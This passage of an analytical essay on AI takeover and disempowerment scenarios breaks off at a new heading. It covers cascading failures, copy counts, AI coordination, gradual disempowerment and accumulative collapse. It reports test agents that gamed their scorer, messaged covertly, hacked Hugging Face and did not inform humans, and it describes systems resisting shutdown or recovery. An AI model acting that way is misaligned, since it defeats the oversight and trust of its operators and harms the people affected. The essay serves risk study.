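At first these systems earn money for their owners and give sound advice so that more people will consult them. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company takes its investors' money and disappears, or a police system that is about to be shut down starts seizing resources to defend itself. Most people understand the general danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and replacing the systems would be expensive. Competition also discourages countries and companies from giving them up, because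 any that did would lose what the systems produce. Christiano points out that a society good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade it to act.

The point of no return comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. After that, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might start a cascade. The disruption from a few misbehaving systems would put others into situations unlike any in their training, causing those to fail as well, and frightened people would make things worse.

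A simple model shows how growing dependence makes this more dangerous. Suppose each failure causes *k* further failures on average. If *k* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) failures in total, which is 5 when *k* is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. Once *k* reaches 1, the expected total is no longer finite. A society could therefore handle many small cascades and still be close to one that it could not stop.

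A cascading failure among influence-seeking AI systems could be harder to reverse than a large blackout, which also spreads from one part of a system to the next but is usually fixed within days. Unlike power stations, these systems would have a reason to resist recovery efforts, because they care more about what they control after the disaster than about pleasing their owners. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that the systems need no common plan, since each might separately find at the same time that good behaviour no longer served its goals.

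Christiano calls the result "going out with a bang", though he also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and the automated army does not carry it out. The leaders try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines. People may survive for a time but have no way to regain control.

### How many copies could run

One reason to fear a large population of AI systems is that it could grow so quickly. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumed that the first AI able to do any remote job as well as a human would appear around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers used for training could then run copies for a total of

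10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and their numbers might soon reach billions.

The estimates of computing power came from a report by Ajeya Cotra and were very uncertain. If a copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, which was the report's central estimate, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky noted that using all the report's central assumptions would give a higher number, but at a later date. More recently, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects the computers used to train a model to be able to run millions of copies by about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human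 speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people, so the two estimates are not very far apart.

Karnofsky used his figure to answer people who hope for a balance of power among AI systems with different owners. He argued that if the systems had goals different from ours and coordinated against us, only the total strength of each side would matter. This is true, but his calculation doesn't show that they would coordinate, and he says little about that in his essay beyond noting that they could send each other emails.

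### Would AI systems side with one another?

AI systems from the same company may be much more alike than people are. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that there might be one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. He thinks this would amount to about ten minds deciding almost everything. If a model is misaligned, every copy probably has the same goal.

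AI systems with the same goal won't necessarily cooperate. Two copies of a system that each care only about their own score could easily come into conflict. Copies are natural allies only if they want the same outcome in the world or care about each other's success.

Systems with different goals might still act together without an agreement. When readers asked Christiano why the machines in his 2021 story never fought each other, he said they were fighting all the time, in dull ways. The marketing systems of two burger chains, for example, compete for customers every day. But both would score better if people could no longer detect bad results, so both would tend to push toward that outcome.

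AI systems might also be good at making deals. One participant in the discussion of Critch's stories argued that uncooperative systems would have a reason to redesign themselves to be cooperative if they thought others might do the same. This skill might also help people, since loyal systems could use it to negotiate for their owners.

However, AI systems with incompatible goals would have reasons to betray one another, and humans could exploit this. A government might offer a misaligned system its own data centre, or whatever else it wanted, if it confessed and helped researchers find others like it. A weak system with little hope of winning a conflict might accept. Kokotajlo's main concern is that people might break their promise, and a system that expected this would stay quiet.

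Rivalry between powerful AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect humans. Britain and France fought over North America, and both made alliances with Native Americans, who still lost most of their land. Humans might be valuable allies at first but become less valuable as AI systems took over more of the economy and the armed forces.

Loyal systems that report the others are a better hope, because a conspiracy needs every system to stay silent. If each of 1,200 systems independently had only a 1% chance of telling a human, the probability that none of them would is 0.99^1,200, or about six in a million. But copies of one model don't decide independently. If the model tends to stay silent in some situation, all 1,200 may stay silent, and the chance of any report would be closer to the 1% chance for a single system. Using models from several companies as monitors would help, provided that people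 could understand the reports. In Christiano's 2021 story they can't, because the dangerous plans don't look dangerous even after someone has pointed out every catch.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated in a way nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on their ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure what they could do, and it meant to keep each agent isolated. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security specialist who said that roughly 200 of the tasks were impossible.

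According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, which draws on the two official reports, agents began leaving notes for one another in May through a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July. On July 8 the agents found another way to use it as a message board, and more than 50 joined within hours. Over the next few days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

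The agents also divided up the work. One agent posted around 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received assignments often delegated parts of them. Of the 30 agents whose records investigators examined, nine had worked on tasks traceable to this coordinator. The agents originally aimed to cheat the test. Many had concluded that they could not solve their tasks honestly, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept false solutions, and they broke into Hugging Face as part of that effort.

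Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), which also reports that the agents worked together on goals they could not have achieved alone.

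Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned "We should obey collective", hesitated, and then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. This is evidence against the idea that copies of a model would each prioritize their own score. The agents may have been imitating how teams behave in their training data, so it doesn't show that they felt loyalty.

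As far as anyone knows, no agent reported the others either. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unofficial explainer, states that at least 20 agents asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 tried. If the agents had decided independently, this would suggest that fewer than about one in 400 was inclined to warn anyone. They probably did not, so the result is better evidence about one family of models in one situation than about AI systems in general. It is still discouraging for anyone who expects a large group to include a few informers.

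OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13, but the company did not work out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. The investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacking. They didn't catch it lying, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have noticed. This is a small example of a problem described in *What failure looks like*, in which people need AI to monitor AI, and the monitors may be unreliable in the same way as the systems they monitor.

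In its own report, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It promised tighter limits on internet access, stronger isolation and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning, TechCentral.ie reports. Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Her judgement deserves attention because she studied the records closely, but nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover, and the steps that remain may be the hardest. The agents all came from one company and faced the same kind of test, so they had little reason to compete. Their behaviour is poor evidence about whether systems with rival owners and incompatible goals would cooperate. They were trying to beat a scoring program, and the published accounts don't suggest they wanted power over people or planned for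 anything beyond the test. They also ran on computers that OpenAI's staff could switch off. To take lasting control of the future, AI systems would have to keep cooperating after people discovered them, survive a determined attempt to shut them down, and eventually become self-sufficient.

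## Gradual loss of influence without a seizure of power

People could lose control of their future by handing AI systems the work of running civilisation one job at a time. The systems would not have to cooperate, hide or survive a shutdown. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors call this process gradual disempowerment. They argue from five premises that it could permanently end human influence, and perhaps lead to extinction, even if AI improves only step by step and no system ever sets out to take power.

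1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and consent.
2. AI can replace people in that work, including much of the thinking and deciding.
3. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people and punishes those that wait.
4. When people lose influence in one domain, they become less able to defend it in the others.
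5. Past some point, people no longer have any means of getting their influence back.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how the process might begin. A financial firm uses AI to trade better than its human competitors, a politician uses AI advice to win an election, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI advisers and the share price plunges, because the advisers had the better strategy. Officials want to change a public service but don't understand the systems that run it. No AI system in this scenario deceives anyone, and people have a sensible reason to continue at each step.

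### The economy

People influence the economy by earning money and deciding how to spend it. If AI does their work more cheaply, they earn a smaller share of what the economy produces, and producers have less reason to care what they want. People also lose their part in running companies as managers leave more decisions to faster software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that this dependence reinforces itself, because the more AI speeds up business, the more AI companies need to keep up. Eventually the staff no longer have the skills to take over again, and removing the AI would risk a collapse.

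People can gradually lose influence without becoming poorer. If AI made an economy produce ten times as much while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6%, workers' total income would stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 6% |
| Workers' income | 60 | 60 |
| All other income | 40 | 940 |

The workers earn what they did before, but their income used to make up most of the economy and now hardly affects it. This tenfold fall in their share of the economy is relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would mean they could no longer get necessities such as food, housing or safety.

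Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment when the supply of something people need cannot grow with the economy. Suppose the workers used to spend 15 of their 60 on land, for homes and food. If land's share of all spending stays the same, its price rises tenfold, and the same plots now cost 150, far more than the workers earn, even though phones and medicines might be almost free. Land prices might rise less if AI helps farmers grow more on each field, but the workers would still be bidding against the owners of data centres and solar farms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which people who have lost their jobs cannot afford to survive.

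The other 940 also has to go to someone. If it goes to human shareholders, then some people have gained what others lost, and humanity as a whole is as powerful as before. Most of the dispute about gradual disempowerment is about this point.

### Culture

So far, a culture could last only if enough of its members stayed alive and working. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have now almost died out. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken if AI makes much of what people read and watch and does most of the work. Ideas that left people lonely, idle or childless could then spread without damaging the economy they rely on. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud goes further in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, where he worries about ideas that pass between AI systems and drift in directions that are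 bad for humans.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the gradual disempowerment argument, but he thinks this point about culture is a great one. He still expects people to keep culture in check through what they choose to consume. He argues that people who fall for harmful AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who flourish. This sometimes works, but slowly, because culture also shapes what people admire, as when smoking stayed glamorous for decades while it was killing smokers.

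*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In its account, misguided values lead to bad politics, which leads to lax regulation and so to faster adoption of AI. As evidence, the paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014. Later experiments give a more mixed picture. Around the 2020 US election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. The users saw quite different posts for three months, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This suggests that people's values are harder to shift than *Memetic Capture* assumes, although a chatbot that knows its user well may be much more persuasive than a feed.

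### The state and the intelligence curse

A government that relied on revenue from AI would, like an oil state, have little reason to give its citizens a say. Kulveit and colleagues add that it could use AI to influence citizens' beliefs, which would make it harder for them to organise. National security makes dependence on AI harder to undo, since a state that removed AI from its armed forces would be vulnerable to any rival that kept it.

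The best-known version of this argument, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), compares AI to oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" when countries rich in oil or minerals do worse for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful institutions invest in people because they expect a return. A state pays for schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a company trains its staff because trained staff earn it more money. A state with an oil field gets its revenue whether or not its people are educated. AI that replaces labour would put every state and large company in that position, with even less reason to invest in people, because an oil state still needs workers for everything except the oil.

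In his own essay of the same title, Drago expects the outcome to be locked in within one to five years of AI becoming better, cheaper and more reliable than people at most economic work. Tax systems, constitutions and armies usually take longer than that to change. A government that stopped needing its citizens' work in 2030 would still have the same judges, voters and police officers in 2031.

Readers who discussed *The intelligence curse* online doubted its comparison with the resource curse. One did not believe the standard explanation of the resource curse. Another thought that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be beyond human control and would get rid of people before job loss became a concern. Norway also complicates the comparison, because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway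 had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and Norwegians still do most of the other work in their country. Its example suggests that citizens can keep their influence if they secure it early enough.

The Gulf states are a harder case for the theory, because migrants do a very large share of the work there and have almost no political influence. Enslaved people did indispensable work for centuries and had even less. Being needed therefore doesn't give people a say unless they can also withhold their work, by striking, leaving or rebelling, without losing everything. AI would take away the power to strike from people who have it now, but other factors would also affect whether governments listen to them.

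In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers it possible that AI will bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had. He also describes a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions.

### Whether people would push back

A loss of human influence in one domain could spread to others in many ways. For example, a government that collects less income tax might come to depend on a few AI companies, which use some of their profits to persuade voters that taxing AI would ruin the country. If the voters agree, the companies grow and the government depends on them even more. But influence in one domain can also help people keep it in others. Voters who still have power could tax the companies early and use the money to pay for independent media, which would help them notice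 the next problem. The premise that the domains affect one another therefore does not show whether people will lose influence overall.

Jedlička's main objection, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies, he argues, debate, organise and fight, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe their bank is about to fail will rush to withdraw their money, and even a sound bank may then fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a similar upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, long before the AI exists. People afraid for their jobs might, for example, elect a government that bans automation in whole industries.

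He is surely right that there would be opposition, but its success would depend on its timing. English textile workers smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Later generations of workers won the vote, shorter hours and safer factories, partly because the factories still needed them. Workers who organised only after AI had replaced them would be in a weaker position than either group.

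A simple model shows how opposition might hold for decades and still fail. Suppose human influence stands at 82 on a scale from 0 to 100, and competition takes away 3 points a year. People win some influence back each year. They win back most when they have lost enough to be alarmed but still have enough left to act, which this formula expresses:

points regained in a year = 20 × *h* × (1 − *h*)

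Here *h* is people's influence as a fraction, so 82 points means 0.82. At that level they regain about 3 points a year, which offsets what they lose. The most they can regain is 5 points a year, when *h* is 0.5. If AI improves faster and the yearly loss rises to 6 points, they can no longer regain as much as they lose, though for a long time the gap is small. Their influence takes about 43 years to fall from 82 to 18, then only about five more to reach zero. Once it has fallen below 18, cutting the loss back to 3 points a year does not stop the decline, because people then regain less than 3 points a year.

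The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real institutions have such a threshold. If they do, Jedlička could be right that people would resist, and Kulveit and colleagues could be right that resistance would not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dependence alone is not disempowerment. People depend completely on electricity but can still vote out a government that mismanages it.

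### Whether it could happen with obedient AI

Other scenarios with many AI systems, including the first half of *What failure looks like* and Critch's production web, end similarly, but the AI systems in them pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if it were easy to get AI systems to do as they were told.

Davidson accepts that this could happen without any AI seeking power, but he thinks the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

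He first argues that if AI systems own nothing, whatever they earn belongs to the people who own them. If they did earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments could tax the rest. In the example above, a 10% tax on the other 940 units of income would raise 94, enough to lift the workers' income from 60 to 154. Such an economy could easily afford to look after everyone.

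A government would still have to be willing to support people whose labour is no longer needed. People who live on dividends or benefits also depend on the state more than workers do. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone whose labour nobody needs can't replace her income if a government cancels her shares or pension. This supports the worry that ordinary people would lose influence, but it doesn't explain how shareholders and the government would lose power too.

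Kulveit replies that legal power may come to mean little. British tax inspectors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Someone could likewise own a large share of an AI-run economy and have no say in how it runs. The comparison partly works against him, because English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament fought a civil war with Charles I and executed him, and it replaced James II with a king who accepted tighter limits. If owners and presidents fight as hard to keep their power as kings did, the process will be neither gradual nor peaceful.

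### Honest advisers

In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a powerful person with an honest and very capable AI adviser could simply ask whether she was about to lose her power. He finds it hard to believe that shareholders, board members and heads of government would all fail to ask, or would all let their own organisations delude them first. Each would have a selfish reason to choose arrangements that kept her in charge, so some humans would stay in power even without cooperating with one another.

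Kulveit and his co-authors question whose interests an AI adviser would serve. Most people who build and buy AI do so on behalf of an organisation, and they will want it to serve the organisation's interests. Even prime ministers and chief executives spend much of their time serving the institutions they supposedly direct. One reply in the discussion describes a hypothetical adviser that politely confirms the danger and tells its user that the only remedy is a massive reform of the government. It then says that it is not allowed to help with anything so destabilising, and offers tips on mental health instead.

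Present chatbots make this easy to imagine, but an adviser that admitted it would give a president enough warning to order a different one. Ordinary citizens might not have that option, especially if governments kept the best systems for themselves.

People may also ignore good advice. Steven Byrnes, another participant, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that gives people what they want will not make them any wiser. An assistant that respects a man's wish not to question his beliefs is aligned with him in an ordinary sense, even if he ends up worse off. Byrnes also points out that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone is sensible. Early in the Covid pandemic, US rules hindered testing for the virus. If half the officials had asked an AI how to allow tests and the other half how to follow the rules to the letter, testing might still have been illegal.

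An argument by Christiano, which came up in the same discussion, suggests that foolishness has a limited cost. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI systems control 1%. The AI systems spend everything on gaining influence over the future, while people spend only a tenth of what they have on it. The AI systems' share of influence is then

1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

This is nine times their share of resources, but people still have most of the influence. They would lose nearly all of it only if the neglect were much greater. The calculation assumes that each person's effort counts separately, so it does not cover cases like Byrnes's, where half the officials can undo the other half's work.

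One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that advisers aligned with individuals might solve the problem, but thought it depends on how hard it is to cooperate. Things may go well if rivals can easily agree to keep humans in charge, but otherwise they could lose control even though they see the danger. Davidson expects agreement to be easy, since a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. That is few enough people to reach an agreement, but the United States and the Soviet Union needed only two leaders to agree and still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons each. They did avoid using them on each other, which is closer to the kind of cooperation Davidson's argument requires. Leaders are much better at avoiding a disaster that would clearly ruin them than at giving up a small advantage every year.

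A participant in another discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, thought that corrigible AI would solve the problem. A corrigible system, in this strong sense, actively helps people understand and correct it. If an ordinary obedient system ran a ministry, the officials might forget how the ministry worked. A corrigible system would keep teaching them, which would help a great deal but take up their time, so officials in a hurry would be tempted to buy the obedient one.

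These objections considerably weaken the claim that every human could lose power to obedient AI. They do not refute the narrower claim that most people could lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. If a few owners and officials still made the main decisions, a very small part of humanity would control the future. Unlike in a coup, power would become concentrated mainly through competition, and the winners might never have planned to rule.

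### Slightly misaligned AI

Davidson thinks the argument is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, and he tries to construct such a case. In it, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build the leading systems, and hundreds of others adapt and sell them. Businesses get ahead by giving their AI more freedom, and people gradually adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. Most people prefer assistants that play down the danger. A minority still wants the truth, but its members dislike handing over control, so they start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy.

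In this story, nobody listens to honest advisers because customers don't want them. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for so long. Millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment during those years. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably improve it, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If they were sabotaging the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

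He may be too quick to rule out intermediate outcomes. The alignment problem in his story is only partly technical, because even if researchers can make AI as honest as they like, companies will still sell flattery if people buy it.

Davidson also argues that society can wait to deal with gradual disempowerment, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have better AI to help. Waiting makes sense when a problem becomes clearer while it is still easy to fix. But in this case, the people who need to act would be losing the means to do so, and in the simple model above, they would have the least time left when the trend became obvious. Some precautions also take little effort now. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human and AI influence in each domain, requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing revenue from AI. These measures would be easier to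 arrange while voters and workers still have influence.

### Evidence from work and business

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, the effects should show up in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used US payroll records to study this. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13%, relative to less exposed jobs, since generative AI came into wide use. The effect could plausibly begin with young workers, because AI can do many of the routine tasks that companies give to beginners. But overall employment kept growing. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology companies, many of which had cut back after overhiring during the pandemic, though this kind of comparison cannot rule out every other cause.

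The group is also small. If it made up 3% of all workers, a 13% fall would amount to about 0.4% of total employment. For the economic argument to hold, human labour in general would have to lose most of its share of income, and a shortage of entry-level jobs is very far from that. The shortage could still matter later, because a company that hires no junior accountants today will have few senior accountants in 15 years who can tell whether the AI's accounts are correct.

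Companies are adopting AI. A November 2025 McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2025*, found that 23% of respondents worked for organisations that were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% for organisations experimenting with them. Only 39% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on operating profit.

These figures are mixed evidence for the premise that competition rewards companies for replacing people with AI. A company that gained nothing from agents would have little reason to keep them, and its rivals would have little reason to follow. But profits might fail to rise because everyone adopts AI at once and customers get the benefit through lower prices. Fear of falling behind may be enough to keep companies buying. The survey data cannot show which explanation is right. They also measure the use of agents, not the decisions that people have stopped making,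 and a company may use agents everywhere while its board remains firmly in charge.

### Evidence from people who defer to AI

The most direct evidence about deference comes from chatbot users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, are among Kulveit's co-authors. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

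To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because the scale has only four levels and a rating of "severe" would count as within one level of a human's "moderate".

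Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending an AI-written message they later regretted. Some told the AI "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since many people who regret taking advice never tell the AI.

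The potential for this kind of harm varied widely by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. In the worst cases, some people asked for a script for every message to a romantic partner, including how many hours to wait before sending it, and others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

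Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models may have changed, people may have come to trust them more, or different people may have started sending feedback.

These conversations are far removed from a civilisation that people no longer direct. The study measures whether someone understands her own situation and acts on her own values. She could do both and have no political influence, or be badly deluded about her neighbours and still live in a healthy democracy. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment would be more permanent and more pervasive than anything they measured. They suggest that the workplace could connect the two. If people who defer to AI produce more than people who think for themselves, employers will favour them, and more of the economy's important work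 will reflect values that nobody fully holds.

The study did not measure whether AI pushes people in the same direction, which would matter a great deal in politics. If chatbots changed the votes of 2% of the electorate at random, the changes would mostly cancel out. But moving 2% of the electorate from one party to the other would change the gap between the parties by four percentage points, enough to decide many elections.

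Its most relevant result for Kulveit's argument is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Companies use such ratings to train their models and compete to please the same users. An AI company could therefore make its customers more dependent without intending to, by giving them more of what they had approved of. However, thumbs-up ratings record how people feel at the time, and people sometimes turn against products they once enjoyed.

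## Accumulated damage that ends in collapse

People direct their future through states, markets and other institutions, so they could also lose control of it if civilisation broke down and these institutions failed for good. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause such a breakdown through many smaller harms, none of them an existential threat by itself. This would be an unrecoverable collapse in Ord's classification.

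### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

- According to the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that make humanity extinct or "cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential".
- According to the accumulative hypothesis, existential risks from AI result from a series of smaller, less severe disruptions that build up over time. Together they gradually weaken the resilience of the whole system "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

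Read literally, the second hypothesis says that all existential risk from AI arises this way, but Kasirzadeh presents it as one route among others.

Her main example of the decisive kind is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them switching it off, or to use the atoms in their bodies. For the accumulative kind, she points to climate change, where each emission seems minor, and to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons.

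The nuclear example shows how hard it is to separate decisive risks from accumulative ones. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh lists nuclear war as a decisive risk, because a few people could start one on purpose. Nuclear war fits both descriptions, since the weapons pile up over decades but the war might last an afternoon. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) that AI systems might gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. Kasirzadeh's distinction therefore mostly concerns what happens before the final disaster. In an accumulative scenario, the last shock is fatal only because of earlier damage.

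### How a small disturbance could spread

Kasirzadeh takes her mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a large system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to other systems that rely on the model. It then grows, either because each system builds on the last one's mistake or because the effects return to where they started, as when a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally the system crosses a threshold beyond which a small push changes it abruptly, much as a pane of glass bears more and more pressure until it shatters.

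Something like this happened in North America in August 2003. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and a software fault had disabled the alarms that should have warned the control room. Other lines took on the load and failed in turn, and about 50 million people lost electricity.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose ten power stations share a city's demand equally, and each can supply at most 100 units. If each is supplying 80 and one breaks down, the other nine can make up the loss by supplying about 89 each. If demand has grown until each is supplying 91, the other nine would have to supply about 101 each, so they fail too and the city loses power. The threshold is 90 units per station. Demand could rise from 80 to 89 units per station and the city would still keep its power when one station broke down, so residents would have no sign that anything had changed.

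In the accumulative hypothesis, AI similarly uses up society's spare capacity. Kasirzadeh focuses on the economy, politics and the military, which depend on one another so closely that trouble in one can weaken the others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures combine into a disaster because a system is complex and its parts are tightly coupled.

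But links between systems also protect them. When one of the ten stations breaks down at 80 units, the lights stay on because the other nine are connected to the same customers. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a failure does not necessarily spread through connected systems, because backup equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency services can contain it.

### The perfect storm MISTER

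Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when people rely on AI assistants for decisions and company, AI agents do much of the work in homes and industry, and even fridges and mirrors exchange data.

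Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. AI assistants adapt their persuasion to each person, and anyone they have manipulated once becomes easier to manipulate again. Criminals break into household devices, at first to steal identities and later to link the devices into networks that attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether an official document, or even a message from a friend, is genuine.

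Democracies now watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian states do. People change their behaviour because someone might be watching, and they lose trust in the institutions that govern them.

Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, each with its own technology and financial system, and automated trading makes markets more volatile. Constant data collection has eroded basic rights. AI systems profile people in discriminatory ways, and many people keep unpopular opinions to themselves.

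Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that they cannot work together to restore order. AI systems that used to make small errors make larger ones in the turmoil, disrupting hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. By the end of the story, recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

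The story is vivid but doesn't illustrate the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh claims that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A better trigger would have been a regional blackout that the world of 2025 could have dealt with in a week. The pathogens, probably the deadliest thing in the story, play no part in the collapse. And the split into two blocs should make it harder for failures to spread between them, because they no longer share technology or finance.

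### How this differs from other scenarios

Kasirzadeh distinguishes her two pathways in three ways. In the decisive pathway, a single superintelligence causes the trouble, it can reach almost every part of society, and each success makes it stronger, so nothing slows it down. In the accumulative pathway, many AI systems cause local trouble, each affects only some parts of society, and people gradually lose the ability to put things right.

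Gradual disempowerment resembles this scenario more closely, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work. Both processes are slow, neither requires a power-seeking AI system, and mass unemployment could be an early stage of either. But after gradual disempowerment, factories may keep running and science may keep advancing in a flourishing civilisation that humans no longer control. After a collapse, nobody would control civilisation as a whole. Survivors might run a valley or a town, and AI systems would not be in charge either unless they could make their own electricity and chips.

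AI reliable enough to replace most officials and engineers should also be good at keeping essential services running. Better AI therefore makes a collapse less likely, but it makes people more likely to hand over their influence. Christiano's cascade of automation failures lies between the two outcomes, since everything breaks down but the systems have a reason to resist repair.

### Whether people would repair the damage in time

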